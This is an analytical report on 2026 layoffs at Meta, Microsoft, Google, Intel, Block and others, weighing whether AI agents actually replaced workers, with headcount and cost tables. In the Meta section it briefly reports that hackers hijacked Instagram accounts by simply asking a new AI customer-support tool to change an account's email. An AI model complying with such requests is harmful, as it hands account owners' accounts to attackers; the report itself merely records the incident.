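On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to the AI agents' poor results. Reuters found that internal data already suggested the agents were falling short, but also that employees were in revolt and some investors were questioning the spending on AI. It could not determine which of these changed his mind.

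Meta went ahead with the May layoffs anyway. If it cut those 8,000 jobs because it expected agents to take over the work, it did so before the agents were ready. The documents do not show how many of the jobs it cut for that reason.

Meta said in March that it would use AI in place of outside contractors who moderate content, Claw Times reported. This was the company's clearest statement that AI would replace people. The contractors are not on Meta's payroll, so any job losses among them will not show up in its headcount.

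### A third of the listed jobs were managers'

Official notices list the job titles of 4,665 of the people Meta laid off, mostly around its Californian headquarters and Seattle. *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huanqiu, summarises Business Insider's analysis of the notices.

| Job | Number | Share of the 4,665 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | over 1,400 | about 30% |
| Software engineers who manage nobody | nearly 1,000 | about 21% |
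| Data scientists | 419 | 9% |
| Product managers | 301 | 6% |
| Marketing | under 100 | about 2% |
| Sales | under 50 | about 1% |

Amazon's count of managers may include many people who run projects but supervise nobody. Meta's count is less likely to have this problem, because product managers are listed separately and nearly half of the managers led software engineers.

A company can remove managers without using AI by having each remaining manager supervise more people. A group of 1,000 engineers needs 125 managers if each supervises eight people, but only 25 if each supervises 40. Meta's new units are close to the second ratio, with 30 to 50 staff under each unit head, according to Politis. Gupta (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* that Zuckerberg later acknowledged concerns about managers' expanded responsibilities.

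The nearly 1,000 engineers laid off are a better fit for the explanation that AI is replacing workers, but, as at Amazon, an even cut across the company would also have included many engineers.

### What the 7,000 were moved to do

Gale's May memo assigned the 7,000 to four new organisations working on AI products, including agents and apps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026). Maher Saba runs one of them, Applied AI Engineering, under the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the unit has two teams, one that builds interfaces and tools and another that carries out tasks, generates data and evaluates results. About 1,000 employees had already received new titles such as "AI builder" and "AI pod lead".

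A pod is a team of three to five people that replaces a conventional team of 10 to 20 specialists. By June, at least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted the structure, according to Politis.

Gergely (2026) reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labelling for AI training. Labelling means preparing the material a model learns from, for example by writing out how to complete a task or marking a model's answers as right or wrong. Meta also mentions producing training data, which supports his account, but the new units build tools and products too, so probably not all 7,000 people were moved to labelling.

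His percentages, 20% to 30%, are plausible. If all 7,000 were engineers from those teams, the teams would have had about 23,000 to 35,000 engineers before the transfers, at a company of 78,000 people.

Gergely calls the reassignments forced. Meta later let some of the engineers return to their old teams, which also suggests that some had not wanted to move. Refusing a transfer would have been risky in a week when Meta was laying off one in ten employees.

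### Headcount fell by more than the 8,000

Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March (Meta, 2026). Its headcount for the end of June still included everyone laid off in May, so the difference between the two figures reflects only other changes.

| | Employees |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 77,986 |
| Hires minus other departures, April to June | −2,514 |
| 30 June 2026, as reported | 75,472 |
| May layoffs still included | about −8,000 |
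| 30 June 2026, without them | about 67,500 |

After subtracting the 8,000 laid-off employees, Meta had about 10,500 fewer people than three months earlier, a 13% drop. The 7,000 transfers don't affect this figure because those employees stayed on the payroll.

Meta's results give only the two totals, without the number of hires or other departures, so the net loss of 2,514 could mean that 3,000 people left and about 500 joined, or 6,000 left and about 3,500 joined. The figures also leave out hires and departures after June.

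According to Gergely, Meta laid off about a quarter of its staff in 2022 and 2023, then hired enough people to return to its 2022 headcount by 2025. If it also rehires for the same kinds of work after this cut, the argument that smaller teams are enough will look weak.

Severance for the May layoffs cost Meta $1.18 billion, or about $147,500 a person. At the assumed cost per job, the company would save that much within six months by cutting the jobs.

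### Morale, outages and the new units' results

Many employees believed that they were training their own replacements. Meta had installed software on US employees' computers that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to train its agents. Staff posted many complaints on the internal network, and some confronted Bosworth directly. In Meta's internal survey, the share of favourable responses fell from 74% to 55%, according to Politis. The company also took employees' use of AI tools into account in performance reviews, Barchart reported.

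Meta's internal engineering data was mixed. Bosworth wrote that code changes to internal platforms had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users had risen only 36%. Engineers with AI tools were evidently producing far more code, but much of it may have been internal tooling or unreleased work. Major technical and security incidents rose 40% and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%, so the average incident took about a fifth more staff time.

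The layoffs and transfers may not explain all the incidents, because the comparisons are with the previous year and some of the deterioration may have come before May. The best-known failure also had a more specific cause. In June, hackers used a new AI customer support tool to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including a dormant Obama White House page. Gergely says an attacker only had to ask the tool to replace the email address on the account.

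His evidence about the teams that people left is more direct, though it comes from conversations with unnamed engineers. Some teams shrank by 30% to 40% and struggled with their workloads. In some, the people who best understood the systems moved to data labelling. He also argues that pods are too small to keep services running, because a team needs at least six engineers to share the duty of answering alerts. A pod of five has only three available when one person is ill and another is on holiday.

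Gupta reported that by mid-June Zuckerberg had admitted mistakes in the overhaul. Meta paused the mouse tracking and improved office perks. At a staff meeting around the start of July, Zuckerberg said agents had not advanced as fast as he expected (The News International, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs*, 2026). He predicted improvement within three to six months, which would be between October 2026 and January 2027.

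There is less evidence about how the reassigned staff have fared in their new jobs. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, meaning one meant to compete with the most capable models. Meta Superintelligence Labs, a separate division, developed it. The model may have benefited from training data that the reassigned engineers produced, but it is unknown whether any benefit was worth taking them off their old teams.

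## Job cuts at Microsoft, Google and Intel

Microsoft, Google and Intel, though regularly named in reports on the 2026 layoffs, contributed far less to the year's total than Oracle, Amazon or Meta. Microsoft announced about 4,800 layoffs, Intel's workforce shrank by 4,000 between January and September, and Google offered some staff money to leave. The Microsoft and Intel figures together equal about 4.5% of TrueUp's total of 196,349. The much larger figures that circulate for both companies consist mostly of cuts made in 2025.

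### Microsoft's 4,800 layoffs

On 6 July 2026 Microsoft's chief people officer, Amy Coleman, told employees in a memo the company published (Coleman, *The latest in our company transformation*) that it was eliminating around 4,800 roles, about 2.1% of its workforce. It is less clear when people would leave. Coleman wrote that the company was eliminating the roles "today", but according to Reuters' *Microsoft to cut 4,800 jobs as Xbox overhaul hits 3,200 roles* (2026), only 1,600 of the 3,200 job cuts in the Xbox gaming division took effect that day. The other 1,600 were to follow in the 2027 financial year, which had just begun.

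Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, including many at Xbox* (2026) reported that the layoffs included 1,600 Xbox workers "with more to come this year". This could mean that the later cuts come on top of the 4,800, for a total of about 6,400. Reuters' version, which includes the later cuts in the 4,800, is more likely. Nusca's *Microsoft’s Xbox will cut 3,200 jobs and divest five studios* (2026) reported that most of the 4,800 were at Xbox, and 1,600 is only a third of that total. On Reuters' figures, about 3,200 people across the company lost their jobs in July.

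The cuts hit Xbox much harder than the rest of Microsoft. They affect around 20% of the division's staff, according to TechCentral.ie's *Xbox blasted with 20% staff reduction in latest round of Microsoft layoffs* (2026). That figure implies that Xbox had about 16,000 employees, or about 7% of Microsoft's workforce, but took two-thirds of the cuts. Nusca reported that most of the remaining 1,600 jobs were in commercial sales. Even if all of them were, they would equal less than 4% of Microsoft's 43,000 sales and marketing staff.

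Microsoft's annual report gave a headcount of about 223,000 on 30 June, six days before the layoffs, so the total includes everyone who lost a job in July. *Microsoft Says AI Isn’t Replacing These Jobs. The Work Already Changed*, an article in the newsletter theheartoftech, put the workforce before the cuts at about 228,000, which appears to be the figure for June 2025. If so, Microsoft shrank by about 5,000 people in a year. Most of that fall was in the United States, where its headcount went from 125,000 to 121,000.

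Microsoft made much larger cuts in 2025. It laid off about 6,000 people that May and 9,000 in July, according to an article on longform.social. The July round, which Fortune (2025) described as about 4% of the workforce, came just after Microsoft's 2026 financial year began, so it falls in fiscal 2026 even though it took place in calendar 2025. If all 9,000 left and headcount still fell by only 5,000, Microsoft must have kept recruiting, hiring about 4,000 more people than it lost in other ways.

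### Xbox's low margins and a change in sales

Xbox had financial problems that have little to do with AI. Its chief executive, Asha Sharma, wrote to staff that the business was "not healthy" and that its profit margins were between a third and a tenth of those at comparable companies. Microsoft had spent tens of billions of dollars expanding the division, including on the purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard. Microsoft is also handing over several game studios to new management. The number is four in Coleman's memo and five in Nusca's headline. If Microsoft sells the studios, its headcount will fall without their employees being counted as laid off.

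Coleman wrote that the roles "are not being replaced by AI". Her statement alone is not conclusive, because employers can have reasons to understate AI's role, but Xbox's weak margins are enough to explain two-thirds of the cuts.

The cuts in commercial sales are harder to judge. Coleman connected them to a reorganisation that places Microsoft's engineers alongside customers to help them deploy new technology faster. Customers that buy AI software may need engineers to make it work more than they need salespeople. Microsoft could want fewer salespeople because it sells more AI, even if no AI model can do their jobs. Coleman also acknowledged that AI can now automate some everyday tasks at the company, but did not say which ones.

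Microsoft's need to fund data centres explains little of its job cuts. At the $300,000 per job assumed earlier, 4,800 cuts would save $1.4 billion a year, less than 1% of the roughly $170 billion it expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Reuters linked the layoffs to pressure on margins from AI spending. But Microsoft (2026) reported that revenue and operating income both rose 18% in the quarter to June, so its operating margin stayed at about 45%.

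The press has described Microsoft's layoffs differently from year to year. According to the longform.social article, Microsoft framed both 2025 rounds around efficiency and AI-driven productivity, but the statement Fortune quoted in July 2025 referred only to "organizational changes" in a "dynamic marketplace". A list of AI layoffs based on press reports could therefore include the 2025 cuts and omit those of 2026, even if Microsoft's reasons had not changed.

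### Paying people to leave

In April 2026, before it announced the layoffs, Microsoft offered thousands of long-serving employees in the United States a voluntary retirement package. Employees qualified if their age and years of service added up to at least 70, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI*. Staff on sales incentive plans were excluded. Eligible employees would get the details on 7 May and have 30 days to decide. The package included cash, health cover and extra time for share awards to vest, usually six months but up to a year for people with more than 24 years at the company.

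Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) used information from an unnamed source to calculate that about 7% of Microsoft's US workforce, or roughly 8,750 people, could apply for buyouts. Coleman wrote in July that more than 30% of eligible employees had accepted. That is at least 2,600 people, which would raise Microsoft's reductions for 2026 from 4,800 to about 7,400.

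Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the programme to cost $900 million, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Voluntary Retirement Offer*. That would be about $340,000 for each of the 2,600 people, more than twice what Meta spent on severance per person in May. The people leaving Microsoft had worked there for a long time and were probably well paid, so generous terms would be expensive. Hood may also have expected more people to accept, in which case the programme will have cost less than she forecast.

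An employer that offers buyouts doesn't have to choose whom to dismiss, but it has less control over who leaves. Fortune (2026) reported that buyouts can appeal to people who want a change, weak performers who fear dismissal and people who think they can easily find another good job. The last group may include some of the staff a company most wants to keep. Employers can reduce this risk by restricting who is eligible, as Microsoft did with its sales staff.

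Microsoft's eligibility rule is better suited to reducing the number of highly paid staff than to replacing people with AI. It selects employees by age and length of service, so a programmer and a lawyer who are both 60 and joined in the same year qualify equally, however much of their work AI can do. An expert quoted by Fortune suggested that companies offering buyouts may still need the jobs done but find the people doing them too expensive. Microsoft has not said whether it will refill the posts, according to longform.social. If it hires younger people on lower pay, its wage bill will fall with little change in headcount.

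Layoff trackers can easily miss buyouts. When a company announces an offer, nobody knows how many people will accept, and the company may never publish the result. To include Microsoft's buyouts, a tracker would have to combine Coleman's "more than 30%" with an estimate of how many people were eligible. A strict count of layoffs would exclude buyouts anyway.

The *Financial Times* counted nearly 50,000 cuts at four companies, PYMNTS reported in July. That count also seems to leave out Microsoft's buyouts, since Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January, Oracle's net fall in headcount of 21,000, Meta's 8,000 cuts and Microsoft's 4,800 add up to 49,800. With the buyouts, the total would have been over 52,000.

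### Google: exit offers while headcount grew

Google relied more on buyouts than Microsoft did. In February 2026 its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, emailed some employees in the global business organisation, which handles sales and partnerships, to offer them voluntary exits. *Google Is Handing Out Buyouts* (Shibu, 2026) describes the offer as an option for people who felt out of step with the company's faster pace. Schindler also urged staff to embrace AI, according to NDTV's *Google Offers Voluntary Exit Packages To Employees Not 'Embracing' AI*. Google excluded customer-facing roles to avoid disrupting its clients.

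Most of the other reported programmes date from 2025. They include offers in the search and advertising division (Outlook Business, *Google Offers ‘Voluntary Exit’ to Employees Across Teams to Reduce Workforce*) and in human resources (Android Central, *Google doubles down on its 'voluntary exits'*).

| Period | Part of Google | Method |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Platforms and Devices (Android, Pixel, Chrome), over 25,000 staff | Exit offer, followed later by hundreds of layoffs |
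| Apparently early 2025 | People Operations (human resources), US staff | Exit offer |
| June 2025 | Knowledge and Information (search, ads, commerce), about 20,000 staff | Exit offer, US staff only |
| June 2025 | Marketing, research and communications | Exit offer, US staff only |
| February 2026 | Global business organisation, except customer-facing roles | Exit offer |

The staff numbers in the table are the size of each division, not the number of people who left, so a headline about an exit offer in a division of 20,000 can make the reduction sound much larger than it was. A company that makes an exit offer may also still lay off staff in the same division. Outlook Business' *Google Lays Off Hundreds of Employees in Android, Pixel Units* reported layoffs in Platforms and Devices after some employees there had the chance to leave voluntarily.

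The February offer was clearly linked to AI, since Google wanted staff who would work with AI and offered the others the chance to leave. But it is not evidence that AI replaced anyone, because Google could still need people to do the work of those who left.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 194,668 employees at the end of March 2026, up 8,949, or 5%, from a year earlier (Alphabet, 2026). It had 190,167 in September 2025 (Alphabet, 2025), so it added about 4,500 people over the six months that included the February offer. Some people who accepted the offer may have left after March, but Alphabet would have had to lose almost 9,000 employees to return to its March 2025 size.

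Google's revenue rose 22% in the first quarter, much faster than headcount, so revenue per employee rose about 16%. AI may have helped staff get more done, but sales can also rise without such a gain, as at Oracle. Cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter, which Pichai (2026), in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed to strong demand for AI infrastructure and AI products.

Alphabet planned to spend more on data centres and equipment in 2026 than Microsoft, yet its workforce was growing in the spring while Microsoft's was shrinking. This suggests that heavy spending on AI does not necessarily force a company to cut staff. The comparison is incomplete, because Alphabet's free cash flow did not turn negative until later in the year, and managers may have hired less after that.

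### Intel made most of its cuts in 2025

The chipmaker Intel has shrunk far more than Microsoft, and most of the people left before 2026. *Intel continues layoffs with cuts to its IT department* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that Intel's workforce had fallen by 27,800 under Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025. That figure equals the difference between Intel's headcount in December 2024 and in September 2026. The table combines figures from Intel's results, *Intel Confirms Data Center Group Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Results* (Millward, 2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Cuts continue*.

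| End of month | Intel employees, including subsidiaries | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 108,900 | |
| June 2025 | 101,400 | −7,500 |
| December 2025 | 85,100 | −16,300 |
| March 2026 | 83,200 | −1,900 |
| June 2026 | 82,300 | −900 |
| September 2026 | 81,100 | −1,200 |

The 27,800 figure overstates the cuts under Tan because it includes people who left in the months before he took over and about 3,000 employees of Altera, a maker of programmable chips. Intel stopped counting Altera's employees in September 2025, when it sold 51% of the business. Without Altera, Intel's headcount fell by about 24,800, with 20,800 of that in 2025 and 4,000 in the first nine months of 2026.

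Intel (2026) recorded $170 million in restructuring and other charges in the second quarter, down from $1.89 billion a year earlier.

Tan set out the main plan in July 2025. Intel would end that year with 75,000 "core" employees, down from 99,500 a year earlier, according to ClickOrlando's *Intel cuts back spending, workforce as struggling chip maker mounts comeback* (2025). The core count excludes subsidiaries such as the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Some headlines reported the plan as a cut of 25,000 jobs, which is the intended fall over the whole year through layoffs and attrition. Others reported it as a cut of 15%, or about 15,000 jobs, which covers only the layoffs that Intel was then completing.

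Intel missed its headcount target for the end of 2025, when it had around 80,000 core employees, assuming its subsidiaries employed roughly as many people as they did in March 2026. The number of core employees fell to 77,600 by June 2026 and probably to a little over 76,000 by September. Much of the 2026 reduction may therefore be the result of Intel finishing its 2025 plan late.

In July 2026, Intel confirmed new layoffs in its data centre group. The Israeli newspaper Globes put the number in the hundreds. In November, Intel cut jobs in its IT department. Shilov reported that this round may also have affected hundreds, but Intel declined to give a number. According to The Jerusalem Post, Intel had not filed a mass-layoff notice in Oregon, where it has major sites, so layoff trackers may not have a reliable figure.

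### Does "a shift to AI" describe Intel's cuts?

Intel was in financial trouble when Tan took over. It had lost $18.8 billion in 2024, had fallen behind its rivals Nvidia and AMD, and was building expensive factories. Many chip companies design their products and pay another firm to make them, but Intel runs its own plants, whose costs hardly fall when orders do. If it loses customers to rivals, it has to spread those costs over fewer chips.

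Tan responded by cutting staff and construction. In July 2025, he told employees that there were "no more blank checks" (Lutz, 2025, *Intel plans to slash 25,000 jobs in 2025*). Intel dropped planned factories in Germany and Poland, decided to close an assembly site in Costa Rica and further delayed its plants in Ohio, according to the financial news site investingLive. Ticong (2025), in *‘Hard but Necessary Decisions’*, describes the aim as stricter financial discipline. Such steps are common for a manufacturer with excess capacity and weak sales.

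Intel's layoffs did not initially pay for a surge in investment. Its cash spending on property, plant and equipment fell 29%, from $8.7 billion in the first half of 2025 to $6.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent far more than before over the same period. In July 2026 Intel said it was "meaningfully increasing" its investment in equipment and factory space because customers wanted more chips, but by then it had made most of its job cuts.

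There is little sign that AI took over the work of the people who left Intel. This is most plausible in the IT department, because AI can help with programming and technical support. Intel also said in July that it was expanding its work with Google Cloud to bring AI to its own workforce. But its spokesperson did not mention AI when explaining the November layoffs, and said only that Intel wanted to become "a more focused and efficient company".

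AI did affect Intel through its customers. In the first years of the AI boom, they directed much of their spending to graphics processors, the chips that made Nvidia dominant, while Intel mainly sells central processors. This probably contributed to Intel's decline, although its factory costs would have been a burden anyway. By 2026 AI was helping Intel. Its data centre and AI revenue rose 59% in the second quarter and 78% in the third, while revenue from its personal computer chip division fell 5% in the third, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

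The July layoffs therefore came in Intel's fastest-growing business. The company told Millward that it wanted the right roles and skills in the group, which suggests that it needed different kinds of staff rather than that it lacked work. Its shares rose about 8% by the following afternoon, although Intel had not presented the cuts as a move to AI. Expectations for its quarterly results, due two days later, could also explain the rise.

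### The three companies compared

| | Microsoft | Alphabet (Google) | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given in 2026 | Changing customer needs; low margins at Xbox | A faster pace and commitment to AI | Lower costs, fewer management layers, a narrower focus |
| Main method in 2026 | Layoffs and buyouts | Buyouts | Layoffs |
| Period for headcount | June 2025 to June 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 | June 2025 to June 2026 |
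| Change in headcount | about −5,000 (−2%) | +8,949 (+5%) | −19,100 (−19%), including about 3,000 at Altera |

None of the three companies said in 2026 that AI had taken over the jobs it cut. Google came closest to making AI the reason for people to leave, and it was the only one that grew. Intel shrank the most, mainly because of losses and factory costs that began before Lip-Bu Tan became CEO. AI probably influenced Microsoft's changes in commercial sales, but the company would have had reason to cut Xbox jobs even without AI.

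## Block and Salesforce: companies that say AI does the work

The chief executives of the payments company Block and the business-software company Salesforce said that AI let them do the same work with far fewer people. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, denied that AI was replacing the people they laid off. Block and Salesforce also sell AI tools, so they gain if customers believe this claim.

### Block cuts four jobs in ten

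Block runs Cash App, a payments app for consumers, and Square, which handles card payments for shops. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees (Kurtenbach, 2026). In his letter to shareholders, quoted by Banking Dive, he wrote that a "significantly smaller team" using the tools Block was building "can do more and do it better".

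The layoffs equal only about 2% of TrueUp's total for the year, but they stand out among those blamed on AI. Challenger attributed about 4,700 of February's job cuts across all US industries to AI, and Block probably accounts for most of them.

Block's shares rose 24% in after-hours trading that evening, according to PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M*. The layoffs may explain only part of the jump, because Block also published fourth-quarter results at the same time that showed strong growth in Cash App's banking business.

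### The argument for one deep cut

Dorsey told staff that Block was not in trouble and that its gross profit was still growing. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI tools now worked well when "paired with smaller and flatter teams". Block had built some of these tools itself, including one called Goose.

He wanted to make the whole cut at once because he preferred "a hard, clear action now" to a slow reduction that would end in the same place, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block cuts nearly half of its staff in AI gamble*. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he said on a podcast that he didn't want to do it "with our backs against a wall". He said acting early allowed Block to be more generous to the people it asked to leave.

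Block's restructuring costs of about $495 million come to roughly $124,000 for each of the 4,000 people laid off. That is close to the $129,000 estimated for Amazon's first round of layoffs and less than Meta's $147,500. Block may pay lower salaries than Meta, and some of the money may not have gone to severance, but the severance terms do not look unusually generous.

A single deep cut spares the remaining staff from waiting for the next round, which is an advantage given what happened to morale at Meta. But Block gave up the chance to cut in stages and check after each one whether the work still got done. In his letter, Dorsey also justified the cut by pointing to tools that were improving "faster every week", so he was partly betting on what AI would be able to do later.

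### Had Block simply hired too many people?

According to DL News, Dorsey admitted that Block "over-hired during COVID" because he had built separate company structures for Square and Cash App, but he said that Block had corrected this in mid-2024. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, also rejected the idea that the layoffs were about "bloat".

The company's recent history makes that explanation hard to accept in full. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reported that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, with rolling job cuts often tied to performance reviews. According to DL News, none of the earlier rounds cited AI. On 7 February, less than three weeks before Block announced the largest cut, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026)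 reported that hundreds of employees were learning they might lose their jobs. Block was already shrinking for ordinary reasons when it cited AI for a cut at least four times as large as the one reported that day.

Ahuja pointed to gross profit per employee, which rose from about $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. (Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing a service.) Most of the 2026 increase would come from dividing gross profit among fewer employees. If a company goes from 10,000 employees to 6,000 and its gross profit stays the same, the figure rises by 67%, whether AI does the departed employees' work, they had too little to do, or the work is no longer done.

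### Block's results by autumn 2026

In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and shipping products faster than before the layoffs and that other businesses could copy its approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). On 3 November, Block reported that its third-quarter gross profit had risen 22% to $3.24 billion, and it raised its forecast for the year.

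商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) concluded from Block's quarterly results that AI and automation were making up for the departed staff. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. A lender can grow by lending more to existing customers, and Cash App had only 4% more monthly users in September than a year earlier.

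The results allow a rough estimate of Block's savings. The 2025 column in the table is calculated from the figures and growth rates in 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). Adjusted operating income is profit from running the business before one-off items such as severance.

| Millions of dollars | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | about 2,660 | 3,240 | about +580 |
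| Losses on loans and transactions | about 363 | 602 | about +238 |
| All other adjusted operating costs | about 1,820 | about 1,720 | about −100 |
| Adjusted operating income | about 481 | 923 | about +442 |

At the $300,000 per job assumed earlier, 4,000 fewer employees should save Block $300 million a quarter. Its costs other than loan losses fell by only about a third of that. Either the average job cost much less than $300,000 or Block spent much of the savings elsewhere, perhaps on marketing, higher pay for those who stayed or running AI models. Product development spending, which covers most of the work Dorsey says AI has sped up, fell 11% to $636 million, according to 商傳媒. Higher gross profit raised Block's operating income far more than lower costs did.

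Loan losses rose 65.6%, faster than lending. Ahuja said borrowers were still repaying well, and a lender that expands quickly has to allow for future losses early. Connecting the losses with the layoffs would require evidence about Block's risk teams.

Good results after a layoff are also just as consistent with two explanations other than AI taking over the work. Many of those dismissed may have had too little to do, or the company may have cut too deeply and not yet seen the damage in its results. Customers go on using software that former employees built, and a shop that has to wait longer for help with its card reader will not switch suppliers immediately. Outage records, complaints and waiting times for support would show such damage sooner than gross profit.

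Block is known to have rehired few of the people it laid off. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) found that it rehired about four in the first weeks, including one whose layoff the company called a clerical error. That is about one in a thousand of those laid off. Whether Block hires for the same kinds of work by about February 2027, a year after the layoffs, is a more demanding test of its claim that AI does the work.

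Rehiring after AI layoffs may be common at other companies. Tech Jacks Solutions cites a February 2026 Careerminds survey of some 600 human resources professionals, in which about 52% reported rehiring for eliminated roles within six months and about a third reported losing critical skills. The first figure gives little indication of how many jobs came back, because a respondent could answer yes whether their company refilled four of 4,000 posts or 2,000 of them.

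Dorsey also has a growing commercial interest in people believing his account of the layoffs. In November he launched Builderlab, a platform that offers Block's internal AI tools to other companies. Block expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter, and attributing the layoffs to AI helps promote those tools.

### Salesforce: 4,000 fewer people in customer support

Salesforce's case is from 2025, so it doesn't count toward the 2026 totals, but its claim is more specific than Block's. Chief executive Marc Benioff said the company had reduced its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 with the help of Agentforce, its system of AI agents. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that the agents had held about 1.5 million customer conversations and human staff about as many, with similar satisfaction scores.

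Benioff's figure of 4,000 was a net change in the size of one department, though many headlines described it as 4,000 layoffs. In a statement quoted in VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025), Salesforce said that support cases had declined, that it no longer needed to "actively backfill" support roles, and that it had moved "hundreds" of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 of the 4,000 are unaccounted for. They may have resigned without being replaced or been laid off, but Salesforce did not give a number for either group.

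Benioff had given larger numbers two months earlier, in July, when Fortune (2025) reported that AI agents were resolving 85% of customer service queries and that Salesforce had redeployed thousands of employees. The redeployment figure covered the whole company, so it is consistent with the "hundreds" from support. The 85% is harder to reconcile with an even split between AI and people. He may have counted simple help-page searches in the 85% and full conversations in the even split, in which case the even split would better indicate how much work AI spared staff.

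The even split fits the staffing figures fairly well, since a department that loses half its conversations could plausibly manage with 44% fewer people. Support costs fell much less, by 17% since the start of 2025, according to Shein (2025) in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs, As AI Takes*. If many of the people left late in the period, the full savings would not have shown up yet. Salesforce may also have cut mostly lower-paid jobs, or spent part of the savings on the agents. For a company deciding whether to copy Salesforce, the 17% fall in costs is more useful than the number of jobs cut.

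Fortune (2025) reported that Benioff had stopped hiring software engineers, support agents and lawyers, but was recruiting salespeople and customer success staff because customers needed help to make AI agents work. Microsoft gave a similar reason for changing its sales teams.

All these figures come from Salesforce and date from the summer of 2025. They are good evidence that AI took over a large volume of support conversations, but they cannot show whether service stayed as good over the following year or whether outside contractors did some of the work.

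### Klarna brings back some human support

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made similar claims before Salesforce did. In February 2024 it said an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its support chats. According to CX Dive, the assistant held 2.3 million chats in its first month and resolved them in under two minutes on average. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 700 employees. Finextra reported that Klarna's workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year through attrition and that Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

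In May 2025 he admitted that the company had gone too far. He told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began a pilot that brought in students, professionals and entrepreneurs to answer customers.

Klarna changed less than critics of AI layoffs suggest when they cite this as proof that replacement failed, as they often do. The chatbot went on handling two-thirds of enquiries. Klarna still did not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance support agents, and called itself "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski wanted the new recruits to take over from the thousands of workers Klarna employed through outside firms, so some of the hiring moved work between groups of people. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents,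 according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. That was about a fifth more than the original 700, so AI was doing more of Klarna's support work than before the company went back to hiring people.

Klarna's figures also show why the share of enquiries a chatbot handles is a poor measure of how much work it does. If handling two-thirds of the chats took the equivalent of 700 agents, the remaining third should need only about 350, yet Klarna was still using thousands of outsourced workers. Some of them probably answered phone calls and emails or did other jobs, but the chats that reach a person are also likely to be the difficult ones. If a company gets 100 enquiries, of which 67 take five minutes each and 33 take 20 minutes, a chatbot that handles all the short ones does only about a third of the work.

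The quality problems date from 2024 and early 2025, when AI models were much weaker, so they do not show what a support system built in late 2026 could do. For the same reason, Salesforce's numbers may understate what is now possible.

### Two large programs rewritten in 2026

Some of the best-documented evidence of what AI can do by 2026 comes from programming. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of the AI model Claude Fable 5 to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the model and that bought Bun in December 2025.

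He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. One copy wrote the code for a file, at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another made the corrections. The first complete version produced about 16,000 errors when the team tried to build it, and the agents also worked through those.

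Bun's existing test suite, which made over a million checks on some systems, let the agents determine when they had finished. Sumner merged the new version after it passed every test on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped. Even so, the rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and the team fixed them. The rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, which would cost about $900,000 at $300,000 each.

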